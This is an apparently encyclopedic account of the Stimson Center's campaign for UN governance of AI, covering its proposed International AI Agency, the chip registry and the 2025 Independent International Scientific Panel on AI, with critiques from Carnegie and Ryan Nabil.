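# The Stimson Center's global governance program and UN governance of AI

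## The program and the UN process it tried to influence

The Stimson Center is a nonpartisan foreign-policy think tank in Washington, D.C. Its Global Governance, Justice and Security program ("the program") works on reform of the United Nations and other international organizations. From 2023 the program's staff campaigned for new UN institutions to govern artificial intelligence. Their target was the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in New York in September 2024. The leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement, and its annex on digital cooperation and AI, the Global Digital Compact ("the Compact").

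The program wanted an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities. It also wanted a scientific panel to assess AI for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate research. It hoped to advance both through the Compact and a global policy dialogue. Governments agreed to a panel and a dialogue but not to an agency. Many others sought similar things, so the program's influence on that result is hard to measure, though its access to diplomats and its timing are easier to establish.

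### People and origins

Richard Ponzio directs the program. He held UN peacebuilding posts in countries including Afghanistan, Kosovo and Sierra Leone, according to his biography from the Academic Council on the United Nations System (ACUNS), an association of UN scholars. At the U.S. State Department under Hillary Clinton and John Kerry, he coordinated the New Silk Road initiative for Afghanistan and its neighbors. He then ran the Albright-Gambari Commission, a joint project of the Hague Institute for Global Justice and the Stimson Center. Former U.S. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and former Nigerian foreign minister Ibrahim Gambari co-chaired the commission.

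The present program grew out of that commission by way of Just Security 2020, a follow-on program that ran from 2016 to 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Strengthening Global Governance*. The commission's June 2015 report dealt with fragile states, climate change, economic shocks and cyberattacks. In 2020 the program published ten "innovations" for the UN's 75th anniversary. So the staff had been designing and promoting new international bodies for years when AI became urgent, and they fitted AI into an existing agenda of UN reform. They knew UN negotiations well from that work, but it may also have inclined them to see a missing institution where someone from a technical background would have seen a different problem.

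Nudhara Yusuf was Ponzio's main partner on AI. *Prospects for Global Governance to Harness AI for Humanity*, by Ponzio, Yusuf and Al Baker, identifies her as lead author of the AI and cyber chapter in the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023*, where the program set out its proposed agency. Freddie Mallinson and Mohammed Shahrukh were the other credited authors that year. Natika Kantaria and Henrietta Skareng joined Ponzio and Yusuf for the 2024 edition.

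By June 2026, Yusuf had become an outside senior advisor and a graduate student at Princeton (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026, *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026*). She is not on the research team for the program's September 2026 report. Rebecca Snyder, a research associate, now writes the main reports with Ponzio, and William Durch, a long-serving Stimson fellow, edits them. Brian Finlay, the Stimson Center's president throughout the AI campaign, died on June 3, 2026. The Global Institute for Strategic Research's *Dr. Richard Ponzio* calls Ponzio's program "Global and Regional Governance Innovation," but the program's own 2026 publications use the older name.

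### How the program works

The program publishes the Global Governance Innovation Report each June and the Future of International Cooperation Report each September. Both have had those names since 2023. The Doha Forum, an annual policy conference in Qatar, and the Global Institute for Strategic Research, a think tank at Qatar's Hamad Bin Khalifa University, co-publish the September report. Most of the program's detailed writing on AI is in two editions of that report. The 2023 edition paired AI and cyber governance with peacebuilding, and the *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024* covered the governance of technology in general.

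The program's staff made AI their main theme only while there was a summit text to influence. After the summit the theme changed to justice in 2025 and then to trust, the subject of *Future of International Cooperation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and Durch, 2026). Some work on AI continued. In March 2025 the Global Governance Innovation Network issued a policy brief on connecting the Compact with the Declaration on Future Generations, the Pact's other annex. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026*, published in June, mostly monitors progress on the Pact. In it the program scored 452 indicators across 40 of the Pact's 56 "actions" and found some progress on more than half. The report also includes the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI in one of ten "flagship commitments" that the program hopes to see completed by the Pact's review in 2028.

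The program reaches beyond Washington through the Global Governance Innovation Network. The Stimson Center, the Academic Council on the United Nations System (ACUNS), Leiden University and Plataforma CIPÓ, a Brazilian institute, founded the network, and partners in Nigeria, India and Qatar have since brought the number of sponsors to seven. ACUNS's *The Global Governance Innovation Network* also reports ninety-five partner institutions. According to the network's website, these are institutional members of ACUNS with an interest in UN research. Joining does not commit a university to the AI agency or any other proposal, so the number of partners is a poor guide to support for those proposals.

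Between reports, the staff tested and promoted their ideas at expert roundtables. Three of these dealt with AI:

- In Paris, on November 11, 2023, they presented the 2023 report at the Paris Peace Forum. The speakers included María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the UN General Assembly, Lorrayne Porciuncula of the Datasphere Initiative, and Chris Sharrock, Microsoft's vice president for UN affairs.
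- In Doha, on December 10, 2023, they held a session on governing AI and "emerging cybertechnologies" during the Doha Forum.
- In Nairobi, on May 10, 2024, they convened a discussion at a UN conference for civil society organizations.

The 2024 report thanks participants in all three roundtables for substantive contributions. Many of the people who discussed the reports also helped make them. Espinosa is on the 2023 report's list of reviewers and interviewees, and Porciuncula is on the 2024 report's. This overlap is normal for think tanks and probably improved the drafts, but it means the roundtables provide little evidence of how the proposals would have fared with a hostile audience.

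### The Nairobi coalition

The Nairobi conference gave the program its most direct access to the negotiations. The United Nations' *ImPact for the Future Outcome Package* (2024) reports that 2,158 civil society representatives and 317 officials from governments and international organizations attended, with participants from 115 countries. Diplomats from all six countries in charge of the summit's texts came to hear recommendations: Germany and Namibia for the Pact, Zambia and Sweden for the Compact, and Jamaica and the Netherlands for the Declaration. The conference also produced about twenty "ImPact Coalitions," working groups meant to help governments willing to champion a particular reform. The organizers wanted civil society to offer governments help as well as make demands of them.

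One of these was the ImPact Coalition on AI and Cybertech Governance. The draft conference program (United Nations, 2024) lists Ponzio as the coalition's contact person and safety, sustainability and inclusion as its principles. The Stimson program's 2023 cooperation report had used the same three principles, and the coalition's statement of purpose repeats, almost word for word, the description of the Paris roundtable held six months earlier. Yusuf was also one of the conference's co-chairs. The coalition is therefore better evidence of the program's organizing skill than of independent demand for its ideas. Another coalition in Nairobi, on digital divides, was also interested in the Compact and was working on online harassment and digital literacy.

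The first revision of the Pact appeared about a week after the conference closed, which left little time to add new ideas to that draft, though several more rounds of revision followed over the summer.

Nairobi and the other meetings do show that the program had access to diplomats. In July 2025, the program and its network took part in an ambassadors' roundtable on carrying out the Pact. The sponsors were the European Union and sixteen countries, including five of the six that had steered the summit texts (all but Sweden). The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI systems, were not sponsors.

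### Funders and partners

Qatar appears throughout the program's publications, which describe its role in different ways. The June 2026 report thanks the State of Qatar, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization concerned with catastrophic risks, for "financial support." *Global Governance Innovation Report 2023* (Ponzio, Yusuf and colleagues, 2023) thanks the governments of Qatar and Switzerland and the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, for "generous support" of the wider project.

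The acknowledgments in the two cooperation reports that contain the AI proposals are vaguer and don't mention money. The 2023 edition thanks the Doha Forum and Qatar's foreign ministry for "support and encouragement," and the 2024 edition gives the ministry a "special thank you." The institutional ties are still close. The Global Institute for Strategic Research belongs to a university within the Qatar Foundation, and Ponzio is a senior associate fellow there. *Doha Forum and partners launch Future of International Cooperation Report 2025* (2025), a Qatar News Agency story in The Peninsula, described the reports as the Doha Forum's own flagship series.

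This evidence suggests that Qatar has helped pay for the program's work and provided a venue for presenting its AI proposals. The acknowledgments do not give amounts or show that Qatar asked for any particular recommendation on AI. Any influence from the partnership is more likely to be in the framing. The 2024 report's final chapter treats the World Social Summit, which was to take place in Doha in November 2025, as the next step after the Summit of the Future, but a program on UN reform would probably have covered a UN summit anyway. The June 2023 and June 2026 reports list no AI company among their financial supporters.

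### From *Our Common Agenda* to the summit

The Summit of the Future took three years to prepare. The main steps for AI were these:

- September 2021: UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for renewing international cooperation. In it he proposed both the summit and a Global Digital Compact. He wanted the summit in 2023, and the program called its June 2022 report *Road to 2023*. A few months later the General Assembly settled on September 2024.
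- May 2023: Guterres issued a policy brief on what the Compact could contain, including a high-level advisory body on AI.
- October 26, 2023: he convened that body, the High-level Advisory Body on AI ("the advisory body").
- December 2023: the advisory body published an interim report. It set out the functions that international AI governance would have to perform and left open which institutions should perform them.
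- January 2024: Germany and Namibia circulated the first draft of the Pact.
- April 2024: Zambia and Sweden did the same for the Compact. Governments then negotiated revisions of both texts until September.
- September 19, 2024: the advisory body released its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.
- September 22, 2024: the General Assembly adopted the Pact and its two annexes.

The program's cooperation report, which proposed the agency and a first version of the panel, appeared in September 2023, a month before Guterres named the advisory body's members. Anyone drafting the Compact the following spring could have read it. The UN's website also carries a copy of the Stimson Center's *Rethinking Global Cooperation* (2022), under a file name that begins with "GDC," the usual abbreviation for the Compact. This suggests, but does not prove, that the program submitted the report to the official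 consultation.

The advisory body's final report came out three days before the Compact's adoption, when diplomats had nearly finished the text. If the body shaped the Compact, it did so mostly through its interim report and its members' contacts with negotiators during the year.

### The advisory body and its recommendations

Guterres asked the advisory body to analyze the international governance of AI and recommend how to improve it. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas of Spain and James Manyika of Google were the co-chairs. The members had no power to negotiate for governments or to bind them.

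In the program's reports, including the 2023 and 2024 cooperation reports, HLAB stands for the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, not the AI body. The board was an earlier group that also came out of *Our Common Agenda* and dealt with reform of the whole international system. Former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven led it, and it reported in April 2023, before the AI body existed. Elsewhere, people often shorten the AI body's name to HLAB-AI or HLAB.

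In *Governing AI for Humanity* the advisory body made seven recommendations:

1. An independent international scientific panel on AI, with experts who serve in a personal capacity and report every year on capabilities, opportunities and risks.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, open to governments and other participants, twice a year alongside existing UN meetings.
3. An AI standards exchange, to bring together standards organizations, companies and civil society and to find gaps in existing technical standards.
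4. A capacity development network of UN-affiliated centers that would offer training, computing power and data.
5. A global fund for AI, to help countries that cannot afford those resources themselves.
6. A global AI data framework, with common principles for how data for AI is governed and exchanged.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support and coordinate the other six.

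The panel and the dialogue overlapped with what the program asked for, but the office fell far short of the separate agency with its own monitoring role that Ponzio and Yusuf had proposed a year earlier.

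## The proposed International AI Agency

The program proposed an International AI Agency in September 2023, and Ponzio was still arguing for it in August 2025. The agency would monitor AI companies, advise governments and coordinate existing efforts to regulate AI. It is modeled on the IAEA but would be much weaker. Nothing in the published design would let it enter a data center without permission or stop a company from training a model.

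### The argument for an agency

Yusuf and her co-authors made the case in the Stimson Center's 2023 cooperation report. It runs in five steps:

1. National rules diverge. In 2023 the United States relied on voluntary guidelines with few penalties. The European Union was writing a law, and China required companies to register products and pass a security review before release. Britain and Singapore preferred to regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone. Yusuf and her co-authors expected these differences to grow as more governments became involved.
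2. Regulators know less than companies. They also have less money. More than three quarters of AI professionals worked in North America, Europe and East Asia in 2022, so regulators elsewhere were at the greatest disadvantage.
3. Competition rewards haste. A company that slows down for safety loses ground to one that doesn't, much as a fishing crew that holds back leaves more fish for its rivals. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training advanced AI, but its signatories were a small part of the AI world and governments had no means of monitoring a pause.
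4. The world therefore needs a common framework, with agreed principles, safeguards backed by audits, and help for poorer countries that want to use AI.
5. A small UN office could not run that framework. Guterres had suggested in June 2023 that a new UN office for AI could follow the IAEA's model. The program replied that a small office might lack the necessary "agility, capacity, and coordination authority."

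Even critics of an agency accept much of the first three steps. The last step is the weakest, because the 2023 chapter gives no budget, staff size, membership rules or voting system for the agency. Without these details, it is hard to tell why the agency would outperform an office, or why a larger organization would be more agile.

The agency would also lack the power to make competing companies slow down together. If competition makes companies cut corners, better coordination among regulators will help only if someone has that power.

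### Principles and functions

Yusuf and her co-authors compared eleven existing sets of AI principles and guidelines and proposed three principles of their own:

- Safety covers familiar engineering failures, such as a chatbot that gives biased answers, and governments can adapt liability law and licensing to deal with those. It also covers hostile misuse and failures of autonomous AI systems, which the co-authors thought could be as serious as human extinction.
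- Sustainability mostly means that the regulation itself must last. It has to keep up with the technology and survive rivalry between major powers, which might otherwise act alone or look for a friendlier forum.
- Inclusion means that every country has a voice and that rules share out AI's benefits from the start. Companies and governments should also be open about where they use AI and what the risks are.

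The agency would apply these principles through five functions. It would:

1. publicize global efforts to regulate AI and raise money for them;
2. advise the UN General Assembly and Security Council on AI and cyber technology;
3. monitor AI companies' safeguards and report on whether they comply with an international framework;
4. help governments and regional organizations work together on using AI for development;
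5. connect the many existing AI governance initiatives so that they can share what works.

Only the monitoring function looks much like the IAEA's inspection work, and it depends on an international framework that governments have yet to write. The list leaves out compulsory inspections, licensing, sanctions and any right to examine a model. Elsewhere in the chapter, Ponzio and Yusuf argue that governments should ban or suspend AI that violates human rights law until safeguards are in place, but they do not give the agency authority to do so. The modest mandate may reflect what they thought governments would accept.

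### The comparison with the IAEA

IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They compare a government's declarations with what they find on site, and use cameras and other sensors to monitor sites between visits. Instruments can also detect the radiation that nuclear material gives off.

As the Stimson Center's 2023 report points out, the IAEA usually knows when someone has blocked its monitoring. A government can cover a camera, but it can't easily hide that it has done so. When North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002, other governments knew at once that the agency could no longer monitor the country's nuclear program.

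Yusuf and her co-authors acknowledged that the comparison fails in three ways. AI has no radiation signature, and from outside, a data center training a dangerous model may look like one doing something harmless. Non-proliferation is also more contentious for AI. Most governments agree that it would be bad for more countries to get nuclear weapons, but many want more countries to have advanced AI, and so does the program. Finally, even the developers of AI models do not fully understand how the models turn inputs into outputs.

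These are serious concessions for a proposal based on the IAEA. The agency might not find a dangerous AI model, or understand one it did find. As a remedy, the co-authors proposed a panel of leading scientists and people from industry to give the agency technical support. The panel could help interpret a model that a company had agreed to share, but it would not help find a hidden one.

### What changed in 2024

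Ponzio kept the original functions in *Opportunity for global governance*, an April 2024 Diplomatic Courier article written with Mubarak Al-Kuwari of the Doha Forum and Sultan Barakat of the Global Institute for Strategic Research. They wrote that the agency's design should reflect any relevant recommendations from the advisory body. They expected resistance from governments and others amid renewed great-power rivalry, but found hope in the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

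Two months later, *Global Governance Innovation Report 2024* (Ponzio, Yusuf and Larik, 2024) proposed giving the agency a role in trade. The agency would monitor trade in AI services and the use of AI to manage trade, and it would advise the World Trade Organization, the UN's trade and development body and the G20 group of large economies. It would also help keep data moving across borders, set standards for energy-efficient computing and advise on supply chains. The most important addition was an AI Chip Registry, which would record where the most advanced AI chips go.

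In that version, the agency's first function was to "improve oversight" of AI regulation worldwide. By September 2024 the program had returned to softer language about visibility, advocacy and fundraising. The Stimson Center's 2024 cooperation report kept the registry and most of the trade role, and added help for countries dealing with AI-enabled disinformation. It also warned that the agency should avoid "operational over-reach." Over the year, the proposal added several subjects and one tool to the agency's role but did not give it power to compel anyone.

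The September report also divided the work into three streams: the scientific panel, which the program wanted to place under the agency; the agency's own monitoring and policy work; and a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership to bring advanced AI to poorer countries.

The Collaborative would pool money from governments and development programs, then buy or develop AI systems and distribute them. It would work with leading AI companies on suitable technology and with local businesses, charities and governments on what people needed. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities had used the name in 2023 for one of four possible types of international AI institution. The program modeled the Collaborative partly on Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

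The comparison with Gavi works for pooled purchasing but is less convincing for delivery. A vaccine dose needs no further support once a nurse has given it, but an AI system needs electricity, an internet connection, computing power and regular updates. According to the program's 2023 figures, only 36 percent of people in the 46 least developed countries were online. The Collaborative would have to pay for much more than access to models, or concentrate on places that already have the infrastructure.

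Making access to AI conditional on accepting monitoring could also have given the agency some leverage. Under the nuclear system, countries that renounce nuclear weapons accept inspections and can expect help with peaceful technology. The program's description of the Collaborative includes no such condition. The condition would not sway a country with its own leading AI companies, but it might matter to many others.

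### How much a chip registry would help

The registry is the program's best answer to the lack of a physical marker. Training a frontier model takes many specialized chips, which few companies can make. Ponzio and colleagues argued that this concentration could make it feasible to regulate AI through its hardware, and that chips are easier to count than skilled people. Governments already do some of this by restricting chip exports to rivals and requiring developers to report to them above set thresholds of computing power.

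But a registry would show who has computing power, not how they use it. The same chips can train a new model or answer questions from millions of chatbot users. A developer may rent them from a data center in another country, so the registered owner may not be the company training the model. The registry would miss smuggled chips and, unless it applied retroactively, chips sold before it opened. As training methods improve, developers can do more with the same number of chips.

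Someone would also have to check the entries in the chip registry. Inspectors can detect undeclared uranium by its radiation, but an undeclared chip in a warehouse emits nothing comparable. Large data centers are harder to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling, but an inspector would still need access to the building or its records to learn what was running there. The program's proposal does not specify who would have to register chips or what would happen to a manufacturer that refused.

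Ponzio and Yusuf seem to have recognized that the problem remained. In the Stimson Center's 2024 report, they proposed the registry and then repeated the earlier concession that AI lacks a clear physical marker. The agency could use a good registry to identify which companies and countries were able to train a frontier model, but not to determine whether any of them had done so, or how carefully.

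### A company that refuses scrutiny

Suppose a company installs 100,000 advanced chips and trains a frontier model in a country whose government resists outside scrutiny. The agency exists, with the functions that the program gave it in September 2024, but the government has not agreed to inspections. The agency could do the following:

- Monitoring: if the chipmaker reports the sale, the registry shows 100,000 chips entering the country. The agency can roughly estimate how large a model the company could train. It can't tell when training starts, what the model can do or which safety tests the company has run. It can ask, and if the company refuses to answer, it can report the refusal.
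- Advice: the agency can brief the Security Council, which has the power to impose binding measures. But any of the five permanent members can veto them, and both the United States and China are permanent members. The General Assembly can pass a resolution, but the company and its government can ignore it.
- Publicity: the agency can draw attention to the case. That may work if the company depends on foreign customers or investors.
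- Development: the agency can offer help with using AI, perhaps through the Collaborative. A country with its own frontier developer has little need of it.
- Coordination: the agency can alert regulators elsewhere, who can restrict the model in their own markets. This is probably its most useful option, though the pressure would come from national governments.

In a comparable nuclear case, the IAEA would usually start with a legal right of access and a record of what the country had declared. The IAEA also depends on consent, and a government can keep its inspectors out. But a refusal is more informative in the nuclear case, because there are few innocent reasons to hide nuclear material. The proposed agency would have trouble telling whether an AI company refused to answer because its model was dangerous, because it wanted to protect trade secrets or because it had no legal duty to reply.

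### Objections to a single agency

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the main alternative. A "regime complex" is a collection of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, with separate treaties, scientific bodies, funds and clubs of countries. Carnegie argues that AI governance involves very different tasks, such as assessing the science, widening access and regulating military use. Different institutions could handle each task with whichever countries were willing and able to take part. They could start with voluntary agreements instead of waiting for a treaty.

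The Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledges that, with nobody in charge, institutions can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and governments can choose the least demanding forum. It cites cyberspace as a warning of how far such fragmentation can go.

The program's strongest reply is that the agency's coordinating function is meant to address that fragmentation, and that a UN body would include countries the smaller groups leave out. Ponzio and his co-authors noted that 118 UN member states, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

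An agency that advises, reports and coordinates could also be part of a regime complex without running it. It would conflict with Carnegie's approach only if governments gave it authority over the other institutions, which the program has not asked for. But if the agency's main job is to coordinate, the argument that a small office could not do this is weaker.

Ryan Nabil makes a more direct case against a single agency in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay for the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*. Nabil directs technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington. He argues that nuclear technology depends on rare materials, large facilities and often secret knowledge, while data, algorithms and AI expertise are much easier to obtain. Private companies also do most of the work in AI. He therefore considers an organization that inspects governments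 and nuclear plants a poor model.

That argument is stronger for AI in general than for frontier models, which do depend on large numbers of scarce chips. The program's case for a registry is a reasonable response to the argument, though it doesn't mention Nabil.

His other objections are harder to answer. Governments broadly agree on what the nuclear dangers are, but experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. The near-term risks also belong to different fields: autonomous weapons to arms control, facial recognition to human rights, and unequal access to economic development. Nabil thinks that a single organization without a specific mandate would struggle to set priorities among them. This criticism became harder to answer in 2024, when the program added trade, supply chains, green computing and disinformation to the agency's proposed work.

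Nabil also cites the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons, from the fall of 2023. It was non-binding, yet five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained. The vote is good evidence that a binding military agreement would be difficult, but weaker evidence about a civilian agency, since Nabil expects civilian uses of AI to be less divisive. He proposes that existing UN agencies handle AI in their own fields and offer voluntary guidance to countries that want it. He accepts that governments may eventually need new institutions.

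The advisory body's diagnosis was much like the program's. In the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, it counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles for AI but found none that was truly global and comprehensive. It thought this caused problems of representation, coordination and implementation. Even so, it recommended only a small coordinating office, and left open the possibility of a stronger institution, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

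The advisory body thus thought governments might need an agency later, while the program wanted one at once. The choice depends partly on how long an agency would take to build. Governments that waited could end up negotiating a treaty during a crisis if the risks grew quickly. Acting early could instead produce an agency designed for the wrong risks, or one too weak to handle a serious case.

### The agency after the summit

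The program still supported the agency after the Compact's adoption. In August 2025, Ponzio, Al-Kuwari and Mohamed Ali Chihi, the new head of the Global Institute for Strategic Research, made the case for it again in IPS's *Embracing the Innovation Imperative*. They argued that a scientific panel needs a policy body to act on its findings, and that the agency could fill that role. They mentioned the Collaborative and the monitoring of companies' safeguards but not the chip registry. Although Ponzio had wanted the agency's design to reflect the advisory body's recommendations, they did not address that body's preference for a smaller office.

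The idea of an IAEA for AI was already famous when the program took it up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed one for superintelligence in the spring of 2023, and Guterres soon supported it. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written after the Compact's adoption, still names those four as the most prominent advocates of a centralized body. The OpenAI proposal covered the most capable systems, while the program's agency would cover many kinds of AI and many policy areas.

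Political obstacles remain. Patrick and Singer (2026) asked at *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI*, a Carnegie event in September 2026, what the UN could realistically do while the United States and China compete for dominance and private companies control most of the technology. The program's proposed agency would require so little of these companies and governments that it could operate without the companies' secrets or the governments' full support, but it would also have few ways to restrain them.

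## The scientific panel on AI

The UN has no AI agency, but in August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the panel"). The program had proposed a scientific panel almost two years earlier. Governments adopted the general idea, which the program shared with others, but left out most of what was specific to the program's version, including the tie to the proposed agency. The panel has forty experts and published its first report in July 2026.

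### The 2023 design

The program called its version of the scientific panel the Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel. In the Stimson Center's 2023 cooperation report, Yusuf and her co-authors wanted the panel to narrow the knowledge gap between AI companies and governments. That gap would also handicap a new agency.

The panel's members would include leading research scientists, among them people who had warned about AI's risks, and people from industry, including owners of information infrastructure. They would write comprehensive reports on new developments in AI and other digital technology and respond quickly to officials' technical questions. They would also address the finer technical points of autonomous weapons and how international law applies to them.

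People who build frontier models know things that outsiders can't learn from published research, which was a good reason to include industry. But the panel was meant to reduce the companies' advantage in knowledge, and their employees may have reasons to preserve it. Yusuf and her co-authors proposed no rules on conflicts of interest and left open how many members the panel would have, who would appoint them and whether governments would approve the reports. They suggested that the advisory body Guterres was about to convene could work out the technical set-up.

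### What the program took from the IPCC

IPCC scientists assess published climate research and do no new research. Tony Oweke describes the process in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article. Governments help define the questions. Experts then assess the evidence and draft the reports, and governments review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. A plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest.

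Approving a summary gives governments a stake in the result, which makes it awkward for them to dismiss the science later. But a full IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. On that schedule, an AI assessment that began in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, would have come out in 2026 or 2027.

The program borrowed from the IPCC the idea of experts who assess research on behalf of governments. It also borrowed the word "intergovernmental," but it did not describe the plenary or the approval procedure that make the IPCC intergovernmental. Both would have been hard to combine with the rapid answers the program promised, because a minister with an urgent question about a new model would wait a long time if every government had to agree on the wording.

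### From the advisory body to the Compact

When the advisory body recommended a panel in September 2024, it also used the IPCC as a precedent, along with the UN's scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. In the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body asked for the annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help with development goals, and ad hoc reports on new risks or gaps in governance. The experts would be unpaid volunteers. Staff from the proposed AI office and UN agencies would support them, but the panel would operate independently.

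By then the panel was already in the draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. The program's 2024 cooperation report quotes the third revision, in which governments would create a panel to make "evidence-based impact, risk, and opportunity assessments." The final text contains the same phrase. In it, governments committed to a multidisciplinary panel within the UN, with members from all regions, that would draw on existing research networks. They left its size, membership and procedures to a later negotiation, to be led by one developed and one developing country.

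In the Stimson Center's 2024 report, Ponzio and Yusuf proposed that the panel also raise policymakers' awareness of AI principles and regulations. It would continually evaluate AI's capabilities and draw on the work of several UN bodies, including the Human Rights Council. They also wanted the global dialogue to consider making the panel a subsidiary of the International AI Agency, which would give the panel administrative support. In 2023 they had described the panel more loosely, as an ancillary body that would support the agency.

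### Whether the panel should belong to an agency

The program argued for this tie on the grounds that a scientific panel needs an "agile policy platform" to use its findings. Without one, governments can receive the findings and not act on them. An agency could also apply the findings itself. For example, if the panel concluded that a common safety test was unreliable, the agency could stop using the test when monitoring companies and could alert national regulators.

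An agency might also give the panel steadier support. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary donations. That is modest support for assessing a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

A policy body can use the findings of a panel that isn't part of it. Climate negotiators use reports from the IPCC, the program's model, although the IPCC is not a subsidiary of the UN climate convention. It was created in 1988, four years before governments adopted the convention. The advisory body compared the link between its proposed panel and policy dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conference.

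Owning the panel would also have created conflicts of interest for the agency. The agency was supposed to promote AI regulation and raise money for it, so skeptics could have dismissed the panel's findings on risk as advocacy. The panel might also have had to report that the agency's monitoring of companies' safeguards wasn't working. Under the 2024 plan, the agency would also have supported the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would have depended on the goodwill of companies whose products the panel assessed. Separate budgets and a guaranteed right to publish could have reduced these problems, but the program proposed neither.

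The program's worry about follow-up was still reasonable. When the panel released its first report, Guterres said that the global dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action" (United Nations, 2026). The dialogue is a discussion forum that meets once a year for up to two days. A permanent body could do more between meetings, which is a good reason to have one but doesn't justify putting the scientists under it.

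Ponzio and his co-authors repeated the proposal in their IPS article of August 6, 2025, this time saying that the panel "could function as a subsidiary" of the agency. They meant it for the negotiations on the panel, which Spain and Costa Rica were leading. Diplomats had been working from a fourth revision of the text since mid-July. The General Assembly adopted the final version on August 26, without placing the panel under a parent agency.

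### The panel that governments created

The UN General Assembly set out the panel's rules in a resolution of August 26, 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which its records show it adopted without a vote. The 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They synthesize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one annual report, and can add thematic briefs when they think them necessary. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive," so they can explain what a safeguard does but shouldn't tell governments to adopt it.

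Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members have to keep doing so. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees can't serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs present the annual report at the global dialogue and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

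Two changes during the negotiations affected the panel's independence and scope. An early draft, from May 2025, gave governments a larger role in choosing members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 20 would have appointed the panel. Governments would have nominated half of the committee, subject to election by a "Plenary on AI," and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. In the final version, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a full list of members for the General Assembly to appoint.

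Diplomats also tightened the limit on military subjects. In the second revision of the UN General Assembly resolution, they noted only that the Compact covers the non-military domain. In the third, they wrote that the resolution itself did not touch military AI. By the fourth, in July, they had extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, which excluded the questions about autonomous weapons that the program had wanted its panel to answer.

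| | The program's design (2023–2024) | The UN's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Research scientists and people from industry; number left open | 40 experts from several sectors, in a personal capacity |
| Selection | Left open | Secretary-General recommends; General Assembly appoints |
| Conflicts of interest | Left open | Disclosure before and after appointment |
| Subject | AI and other digital technology | AI |
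| Military uses | Technical questions on autonomous weapons | Outside the mandate |
| Publications | Comprehensive reports and other material | Annual report and thematic briefs |
| Questions from governments | Rapid technical answers | Up to two General Assembly sessions a year |
| Government approval of reports | Left open | None |
| Parent agency | International AI Agency | None |

The appointments were more contentious than the resolution. Guterres chose his 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, and the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The U.S. delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence," according to the United Nations' *General Assembly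 Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on March 3, 2026, and its members first met in person in Madrid in April, according to its website. Its first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Bengio is one of the best-known scientists to have warned about AI's risks, so on this point the panel fits the program's 2023 description well.

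The panel members' first term runs until February 2029. The General Assembly can decide before then whether to continue the panel, when it reviews the Compact during the session that begins in September 2027.

### What the panel has published

The panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, about four months after its members first met. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The members stressed that governments need evidence to regulate AI well but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for clear evidence. Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

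The co-chairs presented the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The next annual report should be ready for the second global dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

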